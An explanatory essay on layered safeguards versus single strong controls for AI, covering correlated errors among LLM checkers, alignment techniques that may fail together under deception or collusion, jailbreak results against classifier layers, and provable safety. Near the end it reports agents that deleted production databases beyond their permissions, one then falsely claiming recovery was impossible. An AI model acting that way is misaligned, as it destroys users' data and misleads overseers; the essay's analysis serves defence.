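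Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all programs that competent teams might write which would fail on that input. If two teams are picked at random and never communicate, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives the probability that both fail:

P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ,

where p is the average failure probability of one program. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally difficult. So even perfectly separate development produces independent failures only if no input is harder than any other, which hardly ever happens. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions picked at random. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with 0.6. Each coin shows tails half the time, but both show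 tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, though neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose that several employees, who have never met, check the agent's wrong deletion commands. Nine in ten of these commands are clear, and each employee misses them with probability 0.05. The other tenth are misleading, and each employee misses them with probability 0.55. Each employee therefore misses one wrong command in ten. Two employees both miss 3.25 per cent of the wrong commands, over three times the 1 per cent that the product rule gives. Five employees all miss about 0.5 per cent, roughly 500 times the product rule's figure, and almost all of those commands are misleading. Rewriting the screen that makes the commands misleading would help more than hiring a sixth employee.

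Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it took seventeen. They also found that extra versions can make a voting system worse, because on an input that causes 60 per cent of programs to fail, a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority. Layers in the model do not vote, so an extra layer may be useless but does not override the ones that work.

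The formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can do better, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 how designers might achieve this deliberately. If two teams have to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance between the two patterns. The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two layers then fail together less often than independent layers would. This mathematical argument for choosing safeguards that work in different ways is stronger than the argument for giving the same task to separate people.

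### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson (the same Leveson who later criticised the Swiss cheese model) tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. An earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

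Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, while only about 127 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Separating the teams geographically made no obvious difference, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both universities.

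Some of the shared faults were mistakes anyone might make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may even select for common faults, because programmers tend to catch their individual slips before the program is finished, while shared misconceptions remain.

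Adding a second program would have greatly reduced failures, though by much less than the product rule predicts. In the published counts, a single program failed on average about 702 of the million tests, and two programs picked at random failed on the same test about 13 times on average. If a failure required both programs to fail, the second program would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 50. For the same pairs, the product rule predicts about 0.4 joint failures and a factor of nearly 2,000, which overstates the benefit more than thirtyfold.

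Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this problem, and said their result might or might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several of the common faults.

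Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rate is extremely low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. A tester should expect to run ten billion trials to observe even one failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A claim that ten AI safeguards together fail this rarely would depend almost entirely on the assumption that they are independent.

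The question has become practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, but language models have made it cheap enough for people to experiment with. If the same model writes all the versions, though, there is less reason to treat them as independent than there was with the students' programs.

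### Seven alignment techniques compared on paper

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Dung and Mai compare seven of the main alignment techniques to see whether they would fail under the same conditions. Three fit easily into current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings steer the model; in RLAIF, an AI system gives the feedback instead; and in weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Two more, debate and representation engineering, could perhaps be added to these. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. The last two, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, would require building AI systems differently. Iterated amplification has a person break tasks into parts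 for weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

They then list seven conditions that might defeat a technique. In the version published in July 2026, their table amounts to the following:

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
|---|---|
| Training in good behaviour generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
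| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Strong tendencies to deceive appear early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
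| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |

The inexpensive techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai rate RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation identically, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. They conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They find combining debate with representation engineering more promising, if the two turn out to be compatible, because their weaknesses are mostly different.

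The published paper contradicts itself on iterated amplification. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both, and a later passage again lists deception as a possible weakness. If the text is right, the technique has four of the seven weaknesses instead of two, and is no longer one of the safest. The paper is also inconsistent about representation engineering. One passage implies that it avoids dangerous generalisation, but the table and the detailed analysis both list this as a weakness. Debate has the same weakness, so the recommended pair could still fail in the same way.

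These entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, and nobody measured how often any technique fails. They call their analysis exploratory and expect it to change with new evidence. Counting entries gives every condition equal weight, though one likely condition could matter more than several unlikely ones. Turning the table into a β would require knowing how probable each condition is and how often it would then defeat both techniques. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, access limits and other safeguards that work outside the model, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently.

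Methods with different names can turn out to be nearly the same layer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse, but later work found that the two function similarly.

### When one model checks another

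Developers increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models, because having people read everything would be too slow and expensive. Whether the checker counts as a separate layer depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, which researchers have measured.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if each had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. This matters for checking because a second model that makes the same mistake appears to confirm the first answer, whereas a different wrong answer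 would reveal a problem. Models from the same company agreed slightly more. Errors also coincided more often the more accurate the two models were, even after the researchers allowed for company and size.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that two models' accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model that did clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

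Both studies used models that are now old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two such judges each err 8 per cent of the time, the formula given earlier implies that the second would repeat about 60 per cent of the first one's errors, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent.

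Small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) made many more mistakes than leading models, but the mistakes of a small model and a leading model had an average correlation of only 0.07. In the study, the leading judges were wrong about 11 per cent of the time on average, and the small ones about 34 per cent. At those rates, a small judge would miss roughly 43 per cent of a leading judge's errors, while a second leading judge from another company would miss roughly 48 per cent. The small judge would therefore be, if anything, slightly better at catching the leading judge's errors, but it would also wrongly object to about a third of the leading judge's correct decisions.

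Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculates the effective number of votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With the observed correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise that above about 2.6. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, on questions over which people often differ, so some of those 51 cases may be due more to the questions than to the models.

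It is uncertain how much choosing models from different families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 combinations were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing families had no benefit on one set of questions and a clear benefit on another. A developer who relies on a second company's model as an independent check should therefore measure how much the two models' errors overlap on its own task.

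Most of these studies count votes, which is not how layers work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98 per cent of questions. A safeguard that stops an action whenever any checker objects can use a lone correct model, which a vote would override.

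Stopping an action whenever any checker objects multiplies false alarms. If each of five independent checkers wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate actions, together they block nearly 10 per cent. If their errors are correlated, they block fewer legitimate actions in total because they tend to block the same ones, but they also tend to miss the same harmful ones, which reduces the protection. When an outcome requires every checker to give the same answer, correlation makes that outcome more likely. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had chosen independently.

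All of this evidence comes from quizzes, labels and preference judgements. A model that watches an agent for wrong deletions has a different task, and it may have information that the agent lacks, such as a log of what the command changed. It could share fewer errors with the agent than two models taking the same quiz share with each other, or more if it and the agent read the same misleading request.

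### One developer's safeguards against misuse

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on the layers of safeguards it uses against people seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse. Around it, separate programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and can block an exchange as it happens. The company also monitors conversations afterwards, can ban accounts, and pays outside researchers who report weaknesses so that it can fix them.

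In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested an earlier Claude model on 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get round its safeguards. Adding classifiers to refusal training cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers let through about one in twenty of the attempts that had got past refusal training alone. Designers need this conditional failure rate, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that the two layers fail independently. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24 per cent.

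The figure of one in twenty applies to a fixed set of attempts, and people who can adapt do better. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to obtain answers to eight forbidden questions, and four succeeded on all eight. The calculation no longer applies when an adversary searches for weaknesses the layers share.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the company's successor system, which runs in two stages. The first stage screens all traffic using little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The system also combines two kinds of evidence. One part examines the text of the conversation, and another, called a probe, examines the internal activity of the model that is answering. The company reported that the system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of a simpler comparison design.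 Combining the two kinds of evidence follows Littlewood and Miller's advice, because different cases may be difficult for each. But staging reduces the depth of the defence, because the second stage never examines an exchange that the first has cleared.

The layers are also not fully independent. In the 2025 system, the classifiers for questions and answers learned from artificial examples based on the same written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution" of the title. If the list omits a dangerous subject, both classifiers are likely to miss it. The probe depends on the internal representations of the model whose answers it checks. Later monitoring and account bans can address what the classifiers missed, but only after the user has the answer, which may be too late if the knowledge is dangerous.

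Theft of the model would remove most of this system's safeguards at once. The classifiers, monitoring and account bans all run on the company's own service, so a thief who copied the model to another computer would leave them behind. The copy would keep only its refusal training, the layer with the 86 per cent failure rate. The most valuable safeguard to add against theft is better protection of the stored model, because the thief would leave any added classifier behind too.

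## One strong control or many weaker ones

Some researchers think AI safety in general resembles protecting a stored model against theft. They would rather rely on one control they have strong reasons to trust than on several that each might work. Defenders of layering reply that nobody has yet built a control that deserves that much trust.

### An opponent who searches

The case for a single strong control comes from computer security. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. One character, a security professional, describes a program that accepts a kilobyte of input. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a failure, so even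 a billion random inputs a second would not produce one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program isn't choosing inputs at random, and may still find a bad one.

Adversaries also weaken layered safeguards. An added layer helps only with the cases that get past the others, and an adversary chooses those cases. Two safeguards may fail independently on ordinary requests but both fail on a request designed to beat them. Critics of nuclear-style safety plans for AI therefore see limited value in comparing failure conditions, as Dung and Mai do. The failures at Fukushima had a common physical cause, whereas an intelligent attacker can cause simultaneous failures that would never coincide by accident.

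An attacker's skill also carries over from one layer to the next. Suppose each of three locked doors, on its own, stops nine burglars in ten. A burglar who can pick the first lock can probably pick the other two, so the extra doors delay him by a few minutes but stop hardly anyone else, and far more burglars get in than the one in a thousand that the product rule implies. Similarly, no number of consumer antivirus programs will keep out a government agency that knows of an otherwise unknown flaw in the operating system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that published tests have defeated stacked AI filters one after another, though they still consider defence in depth a sound principle.

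The adversary may be a thief, a hostile government or, as incidents in 2026 showed, an AI agent that works around a restriction.

### Removing assumptions

Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from the "security mindset". Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The security mindset means asking which assumptions a system's safety depends on, then redesigning the system so that it depends on fewer.

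His example is a computer that keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. The computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes the password she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has no password, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

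Hiding more keys would not achieve this. If the programmer uses seven keys in seven places, an attacker who has found two of them has probably discovered how to read the disk directly, and can get the other five the same way. The code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets him in. The MIRI dialogue also describes an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, confident that at least one is unbreakable, and an intern at the US National Security Agency who cracks the result in an afternoon.

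The reference entry *Security Mindset* says that a strong security argument has few assumptions, each very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. Having few assumptions matters because the argument holds only if all of them are true. An argument that needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, has only about a 60 per cent chance of holding, while one that needs two at 99 per cent has a 98 per cent chance.

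Layered safeguards need not resemble the ten-assumption argument, because they fail only if every layer fails. Yudkowsky accepts this and recommends fallbacks. The programmer in his example also restricts access to the hashed file in case the hash function can be broken. He rejects a series of weak safeguards with no strong one among them, and fallbacks that make the whole system harder to understand.

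The company with the customer database could follow this advice by changing the agent's permissions so that it could add new versions of a record but not delete or overwrite old ones. A misread request might then create thousands of wrong versions, but the originals would survive. Safety would depend on the database's permission system, which is much easier to check than an agent's judgement or an employee's attention. The permission system would still be a single-point control, and an agent that obtained an administrator's password could get round it.

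### Proof as the strong control

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the demand for a solid argument furthest, and argues that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI systems more capable than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. A proof may be hard to find, but checking one takes only cheap, reliable hardware, so people could use proofs from an AI system they do not trust.

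Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the hardware checks the proof and runs only programs that have one. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI systems would write the program and find the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. AI tools would instead extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. Their plan for preventing a biological attack requires proofs at several stages, from the chips that run the design software to the machines that synthesise DNA, so even they would not rely on a single checkpoint.

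A broader family of designs appears in a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier certifies, in a form that others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

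The certificate may be a proof that covers every input, or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss failures that users later find. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that theory will make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

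For the database agent, the world model would describe how each command changes the tables. The specification might require every customer record to stay recoverable for thirty days, and the verifier would check each batch of commands before it ran. But if the model omits an old script that empties the archive whenever someone renames a table, the agent could rename a table and lose the records even though the proof contains no error.

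A proof holds only for its model of the world, so Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to include every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Such a model is achievable for a small database but very hard to build for an AI system that deals with people. The specification must also define harm, and researchers have only theoretical proposals for a general definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

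Formally verified software has similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

The real risk can be much higher than the bound in a proof, because the proof's model or specification may be wrong. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion if both are right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they are not, in which case the system causes harm with probability 0.1. The total risk is then about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a million times the bound. Tightening the bound to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. A separate monitor that caught nine in ten of the failures missed by the proof would reduce the risk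 to about 0.0001.

### Relying on the other safeguards

Researchers who study organisations have a different objection to layering, which is that an extra safeguard may change the behaviour of the people who run the others.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Any new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are on duty may take less care, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks, which he calls overcompensation.

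Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan at length on his main case of overcompensation, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which was sealed by two rubber rings, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could make the rings less resilient. Four senior managers at the company first supported a postponement, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold also affected.

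Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch, or on procedures that had gradually made the danger look acceptable. One of the managers later said they had counted on the second ring, which supports Sagan's reading.

An extra component can also be dangerous in itself. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on one flight in a thousand, a single-engine aircraft loses all power at that same rate. A second engine lowers the rate to about 0.8 flights in a thousand, but a third raises it to about 1.2, because any of the three can destroy the others. The 40 per cent figure is only illustrative, but Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

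Nobody knows how strong these effects are among guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84 per cent effective, but six are useless. Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. Five guards together are then about 92 per cent effective, and that figure falls only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 per cent, five guards are 99 per cent effective.

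Extra guards can make each other more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects a stronger force to be more willing to fight.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three effects. Infiltration could make extra guards harmful, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not make extra guards harmful, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they cannot replace measurements.

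Bunn recommends taking those measurements during the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with harmless weapons. People outside the guard force would design the exercises, which could show how well forces of different sizes perform. The database company could similarly extend its test of the approval gate by sending the invented commands sometimes to one employee and sometimes to two. If two employees catch hardly more of them than one does alone, the second may be relying on the first.

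The designer Don Norman also warns in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Similarly, an employee who is interrupted by an approval gate three hundred times a day may start confirming commands without reading them. Norman recommends designing safeguards around how people work, because more training will not be enough.

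### Layers that break unnoticed

When one of several safeguards breaks, the others keep the system running, so nobody may notice. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, calls this the fallacy of defence in depth. A driver in Paris rush-hour traffic stays safe because most slips have an immediate effect that they can correct. A technician who leaves a valve closed on a backup pump sees no effect, so the mistake remains until the main pump fails.

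How long a layer stays broken matters a great deal. Suppose two independent layers each work for a year on average before breaking. If someone repairs each fault within a day, both layers are out of action together for about four minutes a year. If faults stay hidden for six months, both are out for about 40 days a year. Halving how often the layers break would help as much as halving how long they stay broken, but a daily test can shorten that time more than a hundredfold, and few engineers could make a component a hundred times more reliable. Rasmussen also expects finding errors sooner to help more than making fewer of them.

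Competition makes this decay worse. Managers can see what a cut saves but not how much it reduces the safety margin. A separate safety department has no visible results when it succeeds, so Rasmussen expects it to be among the first things cut to save money.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the accident to decisions in separate parts of the business. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had transferred it to Zeebrugge, and a different berth and time pressure had changed how the crew docked. Each manager was trying to save money in their own part of the business and could not see how the others' decisions had affected the remaining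 defences. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, although captains in the same company had asked for one.

Rasmussen's remedy is to make the safety margin visible. He proposes tools that alert managers when someone violates a condition the safety analysis relied on, and an index of the plant's current level of safety. The database company could test its backup every week by restoring a table from it, and display which safeguards had passed their latest check.

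### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow is more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents*. He argues that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and are especially dangerous when the system has too little slack to stop them from spreading. Each added warning or safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest, so it may create a new kind of accident.

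At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added zirconium plates inside the reactor vessel as an extra precaution. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The same could happen at the database company if it added a program that restores deleted records automatically. The program would need write access, so a fault could overwrite the whole table with an old copy. Even when it worked properly, it might bring back accounts that customers had asked the company to erase.

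Perrow would abandon technologies whose accidents are both inevitable and catastrophic, and he includes nuclear power among them. For other systems, he favours simpler designs with more slack. His argument works best against redundancy, because redundancy always adds parts. Engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, which usually makes the system simpler. The company does this when it takes away the agent's power to delete.

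### What weak layers are good for

None of these objections provides a single control good enough to rely on. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that the most critical computer systems must typically fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this standard, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how it works. They consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

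They would instead surround the AI component with simpler systems that check its behaviour as it runs. A guard may itself need AI, for instance to recognise other vehicles, and then a simpler or different system has to check that guard. The chain ends in conventional software or hardware that engineers can verify. This is close to Yudkowsky's solid wall with fallbacks, except that the wall stands outside the AI component, where people can understand how it works.

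Layers that rarely stop an attacker can still detect him. If each of five layers independently has a 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who gets through all of them has a 67 per cent chance of setting off at least one. An attacker who knows where the alarms are will have a lower chance of being detected. Layers also use up his time and money, which may persuade him to choose another target. A burglar may lose only a few minutes at each extra door, but that could give a guard who is already on the way enough time to arrive.

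Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related argument about policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that proposals to reduce risk by restricting powerful models to a few closely supervised companies create single points of failure. When many services depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and a leak of the model could immediately end the protection that restricting access provided. They prefer resilience, which means spreading out measures that limit harm and help society recover even if someone misuses a powerful model. For example, better security for the computers an attacker would target helps whichever model the attacker uses.

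Resilience works only if society can survive the failure. After a train crash, however terrible, a railway can revise its signalling and run again. Bloomfield and Rushby say resilience does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks. For those, they would use its methods to detect near misses early, while people can still impose effective controls.

### When each side is right

With a fixed budget, every new layer takes effort away from the others. Suppose a company has twelve weeks of engineering time and can build either one layer or three independent ones. The table gives the probability that the whole defence fails under different assumptions about what the work achieves.

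| What the work achieves | One layer, twelve weeks | Three layers, four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks cut a layer's failures tenfold | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The first four weeks cut failures tenfold, and each later four weeks halve them | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| The first four weeks go on setting up, and each later four weeks cut failures tenfold | 0.01 | 1 |
| An attacker defeats any layer that took less than eight weeks to build, and no other | 0 | 1 |

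Spreading effort across several layers works better when putting more effort into one control brings diminishing returns. This is common with accidental faults, because a first check that takes little effort catches the obvious mistakes. Spreading the effort can still help if the layers are not fully independent. With the shared cause from the beta-factor example, the three layers in the second row would all fail together with a probability of about 0.011, which is still lower than 0.025.

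One strong safeguard is better than several weak ones when each layer is expensive to set up, or when the attacker is skilled enough to get past all the weak ones. Safeguards also need upkeep, so a firm with one safety engineer will probably get more from one safeguard that she tests every week than from five that she has no time to check.

A single strong control is the better choice when every path to the harm passes through one place and engineers can verify a simple control there. The case for a single control is stronger when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. Removing an agent's permission to delete or overwrite records meets these conditions if the permission system is sound and the agent cannot obtain other credentials.

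Layers are better than one strong control when harm comes mainly from accidents or can happen in several ways, or when the available controls rely on models that nobody can verify. The company then has to test each layer separately and make sure someone is alerted when one breaks. Even a verified strong control needs a fallback that works differently if a mistake in it would be catastrophic. A fallback that can only block actions is less likely to cause an accident than one that can also change data.

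## Actions that can be undone

Some mistakes get past every preventive safeguard. How much harm they do depends on whether someone can undo them, and the answer is rarely a simple yes or no.

### Degrees of reversibility

An action is more reversible the more of its effects someone can undo, the faster and more cheaply they can do it, and the less help they need. A user who can restore a deleted file herself only has to notice that it is gone. If she needs a bank or a hosting company to reverse an action, she also has to find the right person there and persuade them to act.

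| Action | What someone can restore | How fast | At what cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file, with a copy in the recycle bin | The whole file | Seconds | None | The user |
| Deleting a file, with a backup from last night | The file as it was last night | Minutes or hours | The day's changes | An administrator |
| Sending an email | The message, while the service still holds it; afterwards nothing | Seconds | None | The sender |
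| Transferring money to the wrong account | The money, if it is still there | Days or weeks | Staff time, perhaps a legal dispute | The banks, often the recipient too |
| Leaking customer data | Nothing, though users can replace leaked passwords | Hours or days for the passwords | Work for every user | The company and its users |
| Publishing an exploit | Nothing, though a patch can close the flaw | Weeks or years | Work on every affected machine | The software's maker and every owner |

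A sent email can be taken back only within the first seconds or minutes. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for letting language models act on a user's behalf, uses email as an example of an action that becomes irreversible after some time. Whether the harm from a data leak can be undone depends largely on what leaked. A company can make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but it cannot change its customers' diagnoses or dates of birth.

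An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Removing a published exploit from the web doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, so recovery depends on thousands of people, some of whom will never do so.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. These labels are useful, but which one applies depends on more than the command. The first two rows of the table describe the same deletion, which would be irreversible with no recycle bin and no backup. A deletion is reversible only while a copy survives somewhere the agent cannot reach and someone knows the copy exists.

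### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which by his account held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said restoring the data was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. A Replit spokesman said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the rollback restored the data from checkpoints, which are earlier states of the project that the platform had saved, and that the agent had made up its answer. Replit then changed the agent to search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

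If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is an unreliable source on whether the mistake can be repaired, so the people responsible need written instructions for restoring the data, and they need to have tested them in advance.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database and its backups when an AI coding agent deleted them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company was using the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a test copy of its system. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent had trouble with a credential and tried to solve the problem itself. It used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad powers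 over PocketOS's account at Railway, the company hosting its data. It deleted a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test copy. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the backups there too.

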